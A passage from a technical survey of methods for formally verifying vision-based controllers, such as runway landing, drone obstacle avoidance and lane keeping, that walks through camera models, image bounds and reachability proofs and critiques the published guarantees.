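The latent variables originally ranged from −1 to 1. After finding artifacts in the first verification results, Katz and colleagues restricted both variables to between −0.8 and 0.8. Their reported results are for this smaller range.

The cut has a reasonable justification. Pictures from the far ends of a latent range are often a generator's least realistic, and a verifier's bounds depend on extreme cases. One odd picture in a corner of the latent square can set the steering bound for a whole cell, and the extra successors then spread through the rest of the calculation. If no camera would take such a picture, leaving it out makes the analysis more precise without affecting its validity.

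Nobody can tell from a latent value whether its pictures are realistic. The cut removes 36% of the latent square at every state, which eliminates artifacts from the proof but also any real runway pictures that only those values reproduce. A smaller set of pictures can only narrow the true steering ranges, so a cleaner map of safe cells is not evidence that the discarded pictures were unrealistic.

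The order of events makes this worse, because an analyst who trims the environment model after an unwelcome result and reruns the proof can in principle keep doing so until the result is welcome. A sound way to justify a cut is to recompute recall over the reduced range. If every training picture still has a close match, the cut has removed nothing that the data contain. It would be even better to fix the range by this criterion before the first verification run.

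Restricting a latent variable would be easier to defend if the variable represented a physical quantity. In a generator that Akinwande and colleagues built for emergency braking, for example, a latent variable represents the height of the sun. Limiting its range would set an operating limit that a crew could read in a manual and follow. The taxiing generator's two latent variables don't correspond to any such condition. Cai and colleagues kept the range of 0.8 when they reanalyzed the system, so their guarantees exclude the same unidentified pictures.

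## Deriving the image from camera geometry or a rendered scene

For a simple enough scene, an analyst can calculate the camera's image from the vehicle's position instead of training a generator to imitate it. The calculation has no unexplained latent variables, but it needs a full description of the scene. In the published work, these descriptions range from two painted lines to a city model with 95,850 edges.

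### The pinhole projection

The usual starting point is the pinhole camera, in which light from each point travels in a straight line through a tiny hole to the sensor behind it. If a point lies *X* meters to the side of the camera's axis, *Y* meters below it and *Z* meters ahead, its image lies at the distances

*u* = *f* *X* / *Z* and *v* = *f* *Y* / *Z*

from the center of the sensor. The focal length *f* is the distance from the hole to the sensor. (A real pinhole image is upside down, and the formulas turn it upright.)

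Suppose an aircraft is approaching a 40-meter-wide runway on the extended centerline, 1,000 meters before the runway and 55 meters up, with its camera pointing level. The near left corner of the runway is then 20 meters to the left, 55 meters down and 1,000 meters ahead. With a 400-millimeter lens, the corner's image is 0.4 × 20 / 1,000 meters, or 8 millimeters, left of the center and 22 millimeters below it. If the sensor is 80 millimeters square and has 16 by 16 pixels, each pixel is 5 millimeters wide. In pixels from the top left, the corner appears at (6.4, 12.4), and the far end of the same runway edge, 3,000 meters further on, at (7.6, 9.1).

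### Writing the camera as a ReLU network

In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) turned this projection into a neural network whose weights they set by hand. They joined it to a landing controller so that a verifier could analyze both together, much as Katz and colleagues did with their trained generator.

A ReLU network can compute only piecewise-linear functions, so it cannot perform the division by *Z*. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore describe the aircraft's state by where the ends of a runway edge appear in the image. The near end is at (ζ₁, ζ₂) and the far end at (ζ₃, ζ₄), so the example has the coordinates 6.4, 12.4, 7.6 and 9.1. This moves the division into the equations of motion, which the analyst must convert to the new coordinates. Cells of equal size in these coordinates cover very different distances in the air. One pixel of sideways movement at the near end corresponds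 to 12.5 meters when the aircraft is 1,000 meters away and to 1.25 meters when it is 100 meters away.

The network then has to find the pixels that the runway edge passes through. For each pixel, it tests whether the edge crosses any of the pixel's four sides. If a side runs from *A* = (*a*₁, *a*₂) to *B* = (*b*₁, *b*₂), the test uses four numbers:

*O*₁ = ζ₁(*a*₂ − *b*₂) + ζ₂(*b*₁ − *a*₁) + *a*₁*b*₂ − *a*₂*b*₁

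*O*₂ = ζ₃(*a*₂ − *b*₂) + ζ₄(*b*₁ − *a*₁) + *a*₁*b*₂ − *a*₂*b*₁

*O*₃ = −ζ₁*a*₂ + ζ₂*a*₁ + ζ₃*a*₂ − ζ₄*a*₁ + ζ₅

*O*₄ = −ζ₁*b*₂ + ζ₂*b*₁ + ζ₃*b*₂ − ζ₄*b*₁ + ζ₅

The signs of *O*₁ and *O*₂ show which side of the line through *A* and *B* each end of the runway edge is on. The signs of *O*₃ and *O*₄ show which side of the line through the runway edge *A* and *B* are on. The segments cross if the signs differ within each pair. The extra coordinate ζ₅ equals ζ₁ζ₄ − ζ₂ζ₃, which a ReLU network could not compute exactly. With ζ₅ as an input, all four formulas are linear, and the pixel's fixed corner coordinates determine the first layer's weights. If the verifier's input is a box over all five coordinates, it includes combinations that no aircraft position produces, which loosens the bounds.

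Take the pixel side from (6, 12) to (7, 12). Here ζ₅ is 6.4 × 9.1 − 12.4 × 7.6 = −36, and the formulas give

*O*₁ = 0.4, *O*₂ = −2.9, *O*₃ = −1.8, *O*₄ = 1.5

Both pairs have opposite signs, so the runway edge crosses this side.

Three identities turn the comparison into ReLU units, max{*x*, 0}:

- *a* and *b* have the same sign exactly when |*a* + *b*| − |*a*| − |*b*| = 0
- |*x*| = max{*x*, 0} + max{−*x*, 0}
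- min{*a*, *b*} = (*a* + *b*)/2 − |*a* − *b*|/2

In the example, the first identity gives −0.8 for *O*₁ and *O*₂ and −3.0 for *O*₃ and *O*₄. Both values are negative, which confirms the crossing. The network then takes the minimum over the pixel's four sides to check whether the edge crosses at least one of them. This runway edge turns on 5 of the 256 pixels.

The result, −0.8, is neither 0 nor 1, the only values the camera model allows. Santa Cruz and Shoukry state that their network produces the same images as the pinhole camera, but the two cannot agree everywhere, because a ReLU network's output changes continuously with its input and a black-or-white pixel switches abruptly. A network whose output changes steeply near each switch could limit the disagreement to a thin band of states around it. A proof would then have to allow both pixel values inside that band.

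The construction needs 68*q*² neurons per line for an image of *q* by *q* pixels. At 16 by 16 pixels, that is 17,408 neurons for each runway edge and 34,816 for both, compared with 256 in the landing controller. At 100 by 100, each edge would need 680,000 neurons.

The world in this model consists of two bright lines on a dark background, with no threshold stripes, shadows or other aircraft. The lens does not distort, the sensor has no noise, and the aircraft can pitch but not roll or yaw. Santa Cruz and Shoukry list the missing noise and the computation needed for extra pixels as limitations.

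Later work still uses camera geometry but bounds the error of a single position estimate instead of tracking a vehicle through the control loop. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023), in *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, designed runway estimators with certified error bounds and tested them on data from event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, extended the camera model to flat targets made of polygons, such as stop signs and runway markings, and to all six numbers that describe a camera's position and orientation. Their error bound holds only when the whole target is visible, poses that give the same image are close together, and the number of wrong pixels stays within a set limit.

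*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) uses a black-and-white image to calculate a set of poses guaranteed to contain the true one. It divides the possible poses into boxes and computes every pixel the target might cover for each box. It rules out a box if the image has a bright pixel outside that area, with an allowance for noise. A closed-loop proof could use the resulting set as the range of possible estimates at each step.

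### Grouping positions that give the same picture

Computer graphics can describe richer scenes as lists of colored triangles. A renderer projects each triangle into the image, colors the pixels it covers and keeps the nearest triangle wherever several overlap. In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues use the fact that, as the camera moves, the image stays the same until a triangle's corner moves into a different pixel. They call a set of camera positions with identical images an image-invariant region.

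Suppose the camera is at (*x*, *y*, *z*) and looks along the negative *z* axis. A triangle corner at (*x*₀, *y*₀, *z*₀) stays in pixel column *a* as long as

*a* ≤ *f*(*x*₀ − *x*) / (*w*(*z* − *z*₀)) < *a* + 1

where *w* is the width of a pixel. Multiplying by the denominator turns this into two linear inequalities in the camera's position. Together, the inequalities for the rows and columns of all corners enclose a region with flat sides.

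These regions can be very small because some corners are always close to the border of their pixel. The drone camera in the experiments has a focal length of 35 millimeters and pixels about half a millimeter wide, so a corner 10 meters away changes column once for every 14.6 centimeters the camera moves sideways. A sideways move of 1 centimeter therefore takes roughly one corner in 15 into a new column, and a scene with 1,000 corners at that distance gives dozens of different pictures within that centimeter.

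The image is the same from every position within a region, so a single run of the network gives the command for all of them. The method therefore needs no network verifier and works for a network of any structure. The program shifts the region according to the command and checks whether the volume it sweeps touches a triangle. It then divides the shifted region into new invariant regions and repeats the procedure until all of them have passed a target plane. None of these steps overapproximates, so the program reports a collision if and only if the modeled drone can collide.

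The controller in the experiments came from a real quadcopter, a Parrot Bebop 2, which had successfully followed several roads. Its network takes 49-by-49-pixel color images and chooses between turning left, going straight and turning right. The model treats the drone as a single point. A turn command moves it 30 degrees to one side, but the camera always faces forward. Habeeb and colleagues placed the drone in 17 scenes, each with a road, treelike obstacles and between 36 and 786 edges. It usually started from anywhere in a cube 1 centimeter wide and had to reach a plane about 10 meters ahead.

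In 18 runs, the exact procedure proved two safe and found a collision in seven, each within 6 minutes. The other nine reached the 30-minute limit. A second version merges regions that lead to the same command into one larger volume, then checks whether any collision it finds is real. It settled all 18 cases, 15 of them within 20 minutes, although for one scene with 786 edges the researchers had to cut the starting cube to a quarter of its volume. Covering a square meter of starting positions to the depth of one full cube would take 10,000 cubes, or about four weeks of computing at 4 minutes each.

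Invariant regions also help to find rare failures. In seven cases, simulations from random points in the starting cube found no collision in 30 minutes because they missed the small parts of the cube from which the drone crashes. A search that moved whole regions found between 1 and 12 collisions in each case, the first after 27 to 709 seconds. Simulation did better in two scenes where collisions are common. It found the first collision within a second, and found 23 and 15 in total, compared with 8 and 3 for the region search.

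### Bounding each pixel over a region

The number of invariant regions grows too fast for detailed scenes. In *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues therefore compute a single interval image for a whole region of camera positions. This image gives each pixel a minimum and maximum value for red, green and blue, and every picture the camera could take from the region lies within these limits.

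The program treats each triangle separately, recording the colors and distances it can contribute to each pixel. It then merges these records, leaving out any triangle that another is certain to hide. Habeeb and colleagues illustrate this with a red triangle at a distance of about 10 and a green one at about 20, against a white background. One pixel shows the red triangle from every camera position in the region, so the program ignores the green one and the pixel's interval contains only pure red. Another pixel may be red, green or white, depending on where the camera is. Its interval runs from 0 to 255 in all three channels, which allows 16.7 million colors although only three can occur.

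The intervals also treat pixels as independent. When the camera moves left, the outlines in the picture all shift right together, but the interval image also contains pictures in which neighboring outlines move in opposite directions.

A network verifier then determines which of the three commands the network could give for at least one picture in the interval image. The program follows every possible command and builds a tree of regions. If a branch hits an obstacle, the program traces back to the region that led to the collision and splits it into smaller regions with tighter interval images, until it either confirms the collision or rules it out.

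This approach settled all 28 runs over distances of 6.5 or 10.5 meters, while the earlier program finished only 15. In a scene with 5,187 edges, the earlier program spent more than nine hours listing 22 invariant regions of the starting cube, while the new one proved the whole flight safe in 48 minutes. The city model with 95,850 edges took 76 hours. Habeeb and colleagues also analyzed a warehouse robot that follows a yellow line on the floor, in five scenes with up to 50,376 edges. They proved all five runs safe, taking 71 minutes to 36 hours each. Five longer runs of 25.5 meters, three with the drone and two with the robot, were still undecided after 20 hours.

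Some of these proofs show little about the controller. In a 68,400-edge model of part of London, the interval images ruled out none of the three commands in any of the 403 regions, so the drone would avoid every obstacle on that stretch whichever command the network chose. In the simplest scene, the interval images left only one possible command in each region, so that proof does depend on the network.

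That simplest flight covered 10.5 meters in 12 regions, so the modeled drone flies almost a meter between pictures. The real camera takes a picture every 33 milliseconds, so the real drone would have to fly at about 100 kilometers per hour to match that spacing. The modeled controller therefore probably makes far fewer decisions per meter than the real one. Safety also depends on the starting position. In one scene, the drone was safe from every position in a 1-centimeter cube, but enlarging the cube to 3 centimeters added a starting position that led to a collision.

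### Scenes fitted to photographs

Building a triangle model of a real place takes a lot of work. A Gaussian splat scene is easier to obtain because a program creates it from photographs. The program fits a cloud of colored, partly transparent blobs until the rendered cloud looks like the photographs. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) calculates the lowest and highest color of each pixel in such a scene over a continuous range of camera positions and orientations.

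A pixel's color is a sum over all blobs *i*:

color = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ *a*ᵢ Πⱼ (1 − *a*ⱼ *h*ᵢⱼ)

Here *c*ᵢ is the blob's color and *a*ᵢ its opacity at the pixel. The factor *h*ᵢⱼ is 1 if blob *j* is nearer to the camera than blob *i*, and 0 otherwise. Renderers usually sort the blobs by distance first. But when the camera's position is uncertain, any of several blobs could be the nearest, and a bound that relies on sorting may count all of them as frontmost. The pixel's upper bound can then be white even if no blob is white. The formula avoids this by comparing blobs in pairs. In an example with three blobs, sorting gave an upper bound of 0.653 for the red channel of one pixel and pairwise comparison gave 0.575, while the highest value in random samples was 0.574.

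Li and colleagues tested the method on scenes with up to 878,000 blobs and images from 48 by 48 to 200 by 200 pixels. They measured how loose the bounds were by the average gap between a pixel's lower and upper color. The gap is 0 for an exact result and 1.73 for a pixel that could be anything from black to white. In an airport scene at 160 by 160 pixels, the calculation took 20 minutes and the average gap was 0.64, although the colors in sampled pictures differed by only 0.07. Splitting the range of camera positions into smaller parts tightens the bounds slowly. In a scene with pine trees, going from 100 to 200 parts reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.41 and increased the time from 48 to 82 minutes.

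Much of the looseness comes from the long product in the formula, since each multiplication widens the bounds. Long, thin blobs also loosen the bounds, because the renderer inverts a matrix that describes each blob's shape, and for a thin blob, small changes in that matrix can change the inverse a lot. In one example, a range of about 1% in a matrix entry became a range from 38 to 52 in the inverse. Li and colleagues refitted one scene with a penalty on thin blobs and got much tighter bounds.

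Li and colleagues compared their method, abstract rendering, with interval images at 49 by 49 pixels. In a city scene with 1 centimeter of uncertainty in each direction, abstract rendering took 105 seconds and interval images took 26 minutes, with an average gap of 0.11 for both. With 3 centimeters of uncertainty, the gap grew to 0.32 for abstract rendering but only to 0.14 for interval images. Abstract rendering allows the camera to turn, which interval images do not. Li and colleagues leave closed-loop verification to future work, so they have bounded what the camera can record but not where a vehicle would go.

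### Bounding a scene object by object

In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) verify the closed loop for scenes made of a few moving shapes. They use three standard control problems: a cart that balances a pole, a pendulum, and a swinging two-part arm. Each object has its own picture, and the state determines how far that picture shifts or rotates.

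For every object, their program bounds each pixel's brightness between two linear functions of the object's movement. Suppose a pixel brightens from 0.2 to 0.8 as an arm turns from 40 to 45 degrees. An interval would allow any brightness in that range at every angle. Linear bounds might keep the brightness within 0.05 of a line that rises with the angle. If two pixels brighten together this way and the controller subtracts one from the other, intervals allow a difference of up to 0.6 in either direction, but the linear bounds allow at most 0.1.

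The program then blends the objects with the background. For one object, the result is

*y* = *α* *Y* + (1 − *α*) *Y*₀

where *Y* is the object's color, *Y*₀ the background's, and *α* the share of the pixel that the object covers. A verification method called CROWN carries the bounds through the blending, the controller and the equations of motion to overapproximate the reachable set at each step.

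Estornell and colleagues computed such sets several steps ahead for color images of up to 100 by 100 pixels and controllers with six layers. At that size, bounding the image took from 4 seconds for the pendulum to 26 seconds for the two-part arm. The sets became looser with every step, especially for the arm's second part, whose movement varies more. They were also looser at higher resolutions, but each resolution had its own controller, so the controllers' behavior, rather than the number of pixels, may be the cause.

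### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | Scene | What it guarantees | Image size | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network (Santa Cruz and Shoukry) | Two runway edges | Range of landing commands for a set of states | 16 × 16, black and white | Jumps between black and white, neurons per pixel |
| Invariant regions (Habeeb and colleagues) | Triangle scenes with up to 786 edges | No collision over about 10 m | 49 × 49, color | Number of regions |
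| Interval images (Habeeb and colleagues) | Triangle scenes with up to 95,850 edges | No collision over 6.5 or 10.5 m | 49 × 49, color | Pixels at the outlines of objects |
| Abstract rendering (Li and colleagues) | Up to 878,000 blobs | Color range of every pixel | Up to 200 × 200, color | Overlapping and thin blobs |
| Object-wise bounds (Estornell and colleagues) | A few moving shapes | Reachable states for several steps | Up to 100 × 100, color | Long horizons |

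All of these guarantees apply only to the modeled scene. Habeeb and colleagues suggest reconstructing real test tracks as triangle models, but a reconstruction will place some objects slightly wrong. This is a serious problem for invariant regions, which are exact only if every corner is positioned precisely, because an error of a centimeter can change the image. The methods that compute bounds can account for such errors if the analyst treats the positions of the objects, as well as the camera's, as uncertain.

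Li and colleagues have tried this for single pictures. They let the trees in a scene move by up to 1 meter and, in separate tests, varied the trees' color and transparency. The bounds still contained every picture. An analyst could treat faded paint or a misplaced sign the same way. But each added uncertainty widens the range of colors, and therefore the range of commands the controller might give.

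## Verifying camera-guided landing approaches

On a landing approach, the aircraft moves vertically as well as forward, and the runway looks larger in the camera image as the aircraft gets closer. Santa Cruz and Shoukry attempted a closed-loop proof for this task in 2022, using the camera network they had built from projection formulas.

### How the landing proof works

The modeled aircraft flies at a constant 25 meters per second and always points along the runway, so the controller can change only its pitch. The state consists of the position *z* along the runway's axis, the altitude *y* and the pitch angle *θ*. Every 0.1 seconds, these change as follows:

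*z*ₜ₊₁ = *z*ₜ + 2.5 cos *θ*ₜ

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *y*ₜ + 2.5 sin *θ*ₜ

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = *θ*ₜ + 0.1 *u*ₜ

The controller sets the pitch rate *u*, in radians per second, from an image of 16 by 16 pixels. It is a neural network with two layers of 128 neurons, and Santa Cruz and Shoukry trained it to imitate sample landings.

For the proof, Santa Cruz and Shoukry convert the state into image coordinates and use three of them: the horizontal and vertical position of a runway edge's near end and the horizontal position of its far end. Each coordinate runs from 0 to 16 pixels, and they divide the resulting space into cubes one pixel wide, which gives 16³ = 4,096 regions.

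For the center of each region, the program runs the network and calculates where the aircraft will be one step later. Other states in the region end up somewhere else, partly because they start from a different point and partly because the network may give them a different command. A formula limits the combined difference:

distance from the center's endpoint ≤ *β* + *γ*(*μ*)

Here *β* accounts for the different starting points, and *γ*(*μ*) accounts for commands that differ from the center's by up to *μ*. Every region within this distance becomes a possible successor. The result is a finite map of regions and arrows, much like the one Katz and colleagues built for taxiing.

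Santa Cruz and Shoukry looked for the largest *μ* that the landing could tolerate, rather than calculating *μ* from the network, because they considered the available bounds too loose. They tried seven values from 0.1 to 1.1. For each one, they built the map and used a logic solver to search for a path of up to 20 steps into the unsafe region. They settled on 1.1. Building and checking the map took 2,000 seconds for the smallest value and 7,000 for the largest, so the whole search took between 5 and 12 hours.

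A network verifier then checks, for each region, whether every command stays within 1.1 of the command at the center. This took 76 seconds per region on average. If every region passes, the map includes every real run of the modeled aircraft.

### Testing the claim

Santa Cruz and Shoukry report that the controller is safe, but the property they verified is very weak. It only requires the aircraft to avoid a small region around one state, 800 meters from the runway and 200 meters up with a pitch of 1 radian (57 degrees). On a normal 3-degree approach, an aircraft at that distance is 42 meters up and almost level. An aircraft that hits the ground 500 meters before the runway could satisfy the property. They also formulate two requirements that are more useful, that the aircraft reach the ground with level pitch and that it land before the end of the runway, but they verified neither.

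The 20-step horizon covers 2 seconds, or 50 meters of flight, whereas their sample landing takes 1,000 steps. (That landing starts 1,000 meters up and 1,000 meters away, which means a 45-degree descent. Its stated positions at steps 1 and 300 are 922 meters apart, although the aircraft can fly only about 750 meters in that time, so the run apparently used other settings.)

It is also unclear whether Santa Cruz and Shoukry checked the network on all 4,096 regions. They give running times for 100 random regions and for regions 1 to 500, at most 600 in total, and never state that they checked the rest. At 76 seconds each, checking every region would take about 86 hours on one computer, which is quite feasible, especially since the checks are independent and could run in parallel.

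The condition checked in each region is lenient. Since 1.1 radians per second is 63 degrees per second, two states in the same region may receive commands that differ by more than any normal pitch change on an approach.

If the published formulas are correct, the proof should have failed with a tolerance that large. The formulas give *β* = 2.7 pixels for a state half a pixel from the center in all three coordinates, and *γ* adds 2.6 pixels at *μ* = 1.1. The map must then allow a shift of 5.3 pixels in every step on a grid only 16 pixels wide, so most regions would have a path to the unsafe one within a few steps. The program presumably used tighter bounds than the published ones.

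The formulas that convert the aircraft's state into image coordinates also have a problem with pitch. They keep the near end of the runway at the same place in the image when the aircraft pitches, whereas with a real camera everything in the image moves. For the 400-millimeter lens and 5-millimeter pixels of the earlier example, a pitch change of 5 degrees would shift the near end by about 7 pixels. The far end's horizontal position depends on pitch only through its cosine, so an aircraft pointing 10 degrees up falls in the same region as one pointing 10 degrees down.

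Even a complete proof with corrected formulas would apply only to a much simplified aircraft. The model leaves out sideways motion and wind, and it assumes the aircraft always flies where its nose points, whereas real aircraft usually touch down with the nose slightly up while still descending.

### Certifying the position estimate

In their 2023 work on certified runway estimators, Santa Cruz and Shoukry again divide the possible states into regions. For each region, a program computes a mask containing every pixel where the runway could appear when seen from anywhere in that region. Applying the mask to a camera image removes everything outside the mask, such as other objects and noise. A line detector then tests whether the remaining pixels could be a runway seen from that region.

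The region that passes this test is the certified region. An ordinary neural network also estimates the position. The system uses that estimate if it lies in the certified region, and otherwise uses the region's center.

Computing the masks requires the range of each pixel's value over a whole region. This is easy to find if the value only rises as an input rises, because the extremes are then at the ends of the input's range. Mixed monotonicity extends this to functions that sometimes fall, provided there is a known limit on how steeply they fall. Suppose a function *g* has a slope of at least −0.1 between 0 and 2. It can fall by at most 0.2 over that range, so all its values lie between *g*(0) − 0.2 and *g*(2) + 0.2.

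The guarantee is

error ≤ 4 *L* *δ*

where *δ* is the radius of a region and *L* limits how much the state can change when the image coordinates change by one unit. It depends on two assumptions about the rest of the scene. Nothing else may look like a runway, and no other object or noise may touch the pixels that the runway could occupy from the true region.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry tested the method on a model runway 20 centimeters wide and 30 centimeters long, using an event camera. The camera was 0.8 to 1 meter above the model and 1.6 to 1.8 meters away, so it pointed down at 24 to 32 degrees instead of the 3 degrees of a normal approach. Computing the masks for 27 regions took about 9 hours. The camera recorded 1,320 images, but they give errors for only two, 0.078 and 0.045 in mixed units of meters and radians. A system that ignored the camera and always guessed the middle of the tested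 range would be off by at most 0.17. Santa Cruz and Shoukry give no value for *L*, so readers can't calculate the bound from the paper.

Santa Cruz and colleagues published numerical bounds in 2026. They train a network on images from their geometric camera model and test it on a grid of poses, which are combinations of position and orientation. The following formula extends the test to all poses between the grid points:

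error ≤ (*δ* + *η*)(*L*₁*L*₂ + 1) + *ε*

In this formula, *ε* is the largest error on the grid, *η* is the grid's spacing, and *δ* is the greatest distance between two poses that produce the same picture. *L*₁ limits how fast the picture can change with the pose, and *L*₂ limits how fast the estimate can change with the picture.

For model runway markings of 30 by 10 centimeters, the grid had 5.8 million poses, spaced 50 millimeters and 5 degrees apart. The camera was between 1.2 and 4 meters away, and all the pictures were synthetic. The largest position error was 1,963 millimeters. With *δ* = 0, *L*₁ = 1 and *L*₂ = 0.398, the certified bound is

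50 × 1.398 + 1,963 = 2,033 millimeters

and the bound for the orientation is 31.5 degrees. No pose in the test is more than 1.64 meters and 20 degrees from the middle of the range, so a constant guess would have a better guarantee than the network.

Typical estimates were much better, with a median error of 128 millimeters and 2.5 degrees on 10,000 random poses. An established geometric method, which matches the individual marks on the runway, had a median error of 23 millimeters, but it found no usable pose in about one picture in ten. The network always gave an estimate.

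The constants in the certified bound are also doubtful. When the camera moves 50 millimeters, a good estimate should move about 50 millimeters too, but a product *L*₁*L*₂ of 0.398 would limit its movement to 20. The estimate could then come within 128 millimeters of the truth for only about a sixth of the tested distances, yet half of all the estimates were that close, so the true product must be larger. *L*₁ has no finite value for a black-and-white picture, because the slightest movement can switch a pixel. The published bound is therefore not a proven limit, although a product of 1 would raise it by only 30 millimeters, since most of it comes from the error on the grid.

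### Small movements around a photograph

Other work on landing also focuses on perception. According to *LARD 2.0* (2026), a paper on runway image datasets, Kouvaros and colleagues applied formal verification to networks that find key points on a runway. Their guarantees cover only this perception stage. Valentin and colleagues instead monitor the estimates during flight.

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, start from a real photograph and ask what the camera would have seen from a slightly different pose. For a flat scene such as a runway, a 3-by-3 matrix called a homography gives the answer:

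*H* = *K*(*R* − *t* *n*ᵀ/*d*)*K*⁻¹

The matrix *K* contains the camera's focal length and image center. *R* and *t* describe how the camera turned and moved, and *n* and *d* give the flat surface's orientation and distance. The formula maps each pixel of the new image to its position in the old one, so the analysis needs neither a trained image generator nor a full model of the airport.

Like Estornell and colleagues, Durand and colleagues bound each pixel's brightness between linear functions of the movement. Their program fits these lines to the brightness at sample points. The brightness might cross a line between two samples, but a known maximum slope limits how far. For example, if the gap between the brightness and the line can change by at most 2 units per degree and the samples are 0.01 degrees apart, every point is within 0.005 degrees of a sample, so the largest crossing can exceed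 the largest one at a sample by at most 0.01 units. Shifting the line by the largest crossing at a sample plus 0.01 units makes the bound valid everywhere.

Durand and colleagues tried to certify a network that decides whether the runway is visible in an image, which helps the pilot choose between continuing the approach and going around. They could certify its answer for 16% of the test images when the camera moved by up to 10 centimeters, and for 1% when it turned by up to 1 degree. They had not trained the network to be robust. Failure to certify an image does not necessarily mean that one of these camera movements would make the network answer wrongly, because the limits on pixel values used for certification also allow images that no camera movement would produce.

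The two results differ because moving the camera 10 centimeters sideways shifts a runway 500 meters away by only about 0.01 degrees in the picture, whereas turning it by 1 degree shifts the runway by the full degree. Surprisingly, even such a small sideways movement prevented certification for most images. When the camera changes position, the homography is exact only if the scene is flat, so trees and buildings around the runway can invalidate it. For pure rotations, *t* is zero and the scene can have any shape.

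Each of these certificates covers far too little to verify an approach one photograph at a time. At 25 meters per second, an aircraft flies 10 centimeters in 4 milliseconds.

### What a proof of the whole landing needs

To draw a conclusion about landing from an error bound, an analyst has to add models of the controller and the aircraft's motion, then compute the reachable set for every estimate the bound allows. The result depends on how tight the bound is. If the bound allows the altitude estimate to be 3 meters too high throughout the approach, a controller following a 3-degree path could keep the aircraft 3 meters too low, and the aircraft would then reach the ground 57 meters early.

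The bound also has to hold at every point of the approach. Santa Cruz and colleagues require the whole target to be visible for their guarantee to hold, but runway markings move out of the camera's view shortly before touchdown. They leave the analysis of successive images to future work and suggest combining each certified set with a prediction from the aircraft's motion. That could narrow the estimate considerably, because an aircraft moves only a short distance between images. Recent closed-loop research has not filled this gap, as Akinwande and colleagues tested their 2026 methods on taxiing and emergency braking.

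### Landing with a perception contract

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) carries an error bound through a whole approach, but obtains the bound from samples. A perception contract specifies, for each true state, a ball of estimates that the perception software may return. The software's estimate must always lie in the ball, and the aircraft must stay safe whichever estimate in the ball the controller receives. If both conditions hold, the landing is safe.

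In their system, a neural network finds key points on the runway, and a geometric algorithm calculates the aircraft's pose from them. This software is too complex for network verifiers. Li and colleagues therefore ran it on 40,000 simulated pictures and fitted the balls to the results. They wanted the contract to contain at least 90% of all estimates, with 99.9% confidence. Allowing a margin of one percentage point, this takes

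*n* = ln(1,000) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 34,500

samples, of which at least 91% must lie in their balls. The final contract contained 92.4%.

The simulated aircraft starts 120 meters up and flies down a 3-degree slope at 10 meters per second, so the approach takes almost four minutes. It must stay within a series of boxes that get smaller toward the runway, or abort the landing. Li and colleagues varied the strength of the ambient light from 0.2 to 1.2 in the simulator's units and the angle of the sun from −6 to 34 degrees.

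Their program begins with all these conditions and computes the reachable set. If part of the set leaves the boxes, the program divides the starting states into smaller groups and removes lighting conditions in which the estimates are poor. It then fits a new contract and tries again. After 12 rounds, it found a set of conditions for which the contract keeps the aircraft inside the boxes:

| Ambient light | Sun angle | Result |
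|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | Most angles | Many conditions excluded because perception is poor |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 14° to 23° | Safe under the contract, because the sun makes up for the weak ambient light |
| 0.95 to 1.1 | 14° to 23° | Excluded because glare hides the key points |
| Above 1.15 | Most angles | Many conditions excluded because perception is poor |

The glare result would be easy to miss in ordinary testing because it occurs when the ambient light is close to its nominal value of 1. Before a crew could use these limits, someone would have to convert the simulator's brightness scale into measurements at an airport.

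The exclusions seem justified. The aircraft left the boxes in 8 of 10 simulated approaches under the excluded conditions, but stayed inside them in all 30 approaches under the accepted conditions.

These 30 successes support the safety claim better than the contract does. The contract guarantees safety only if every estimate lies in its ball. In the 30 simulations, 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates did, so about 14 per approach fell outside. One approach left the computed reachable set, although it stayed inside the boxes. But 30 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%, at 95% confidence.

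Li and colleagues applied the same method to a drone that flies through a series of gates. The drone's perception was so sensitive to the conditions that they required only 70% of its estimates to lie within the contract. All 20 simulated flights under the accepted conditions succeeded, while 19 of the 20 under other conditions failed.

The safe result for landing also applies only to a very small set of starting states. The aircraft starts in a space 10 meters long, 10 meters wide and 4 meters high, with its heading within 0.06 degrees of the runway's. Li and colleagues then tried a larger space, with starting altitudes from 100 to 140 meters instead of 118 to 122, and the program returned a group of starting states and lighting conditions as a counterexample. The aircraft left the boxes in all 30 simulated approaches from that group.

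## Verifying lane keeping in simulation and on small vehicles

The perception contract for landing started from data, and a program then searched for conditions in which the contract kept the aircraft safe. An earlier method for lane keeping works in the opposite order. It first calculates how large an error in the estimate can be before the car's position gets worse, then measures how often the real network's errors stay within that limit. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) proposed the method, and *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) developed it further.

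### Letting the safety requirement set the error limit

The vehicle is a Polaris GEM e2, a small electric car, which drives at 2.8 meters per second in the Gazebo simulator. A public network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in color images of 512 by 256 pixels. Further software fits curves to the markings and calculates the car's distance *d* from the center of the lane and the angle *ψ* between the car and the lane. Every 0.1 seconds, a standard steering rule called the Stanley controller converts these into a steering angle of at most 35 degrees:

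*δ* = *ψ* + arctan(0.45 *d* / 2.8)

The lane is 4 meters wide, and a run becomes unsafe when the middle of the front axle is more than 2 meters from the center. (By then, half the car is already outside the lane.)

For the proof, Hsieh and colleagues replace the camera and LaneNet with a function that returns a set of possible estimates. They divide the offsets up to 1.2 meters and the headings up to 15 degrees into cells, and each cell *i* gets its own ball of estimates:

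*R*ᵢ(*z*₀) = {*z* : ‖*z* − (*A*ᵢ*z*₀ + *b*ᵢ)‖ ≤ *r*ᵢ}

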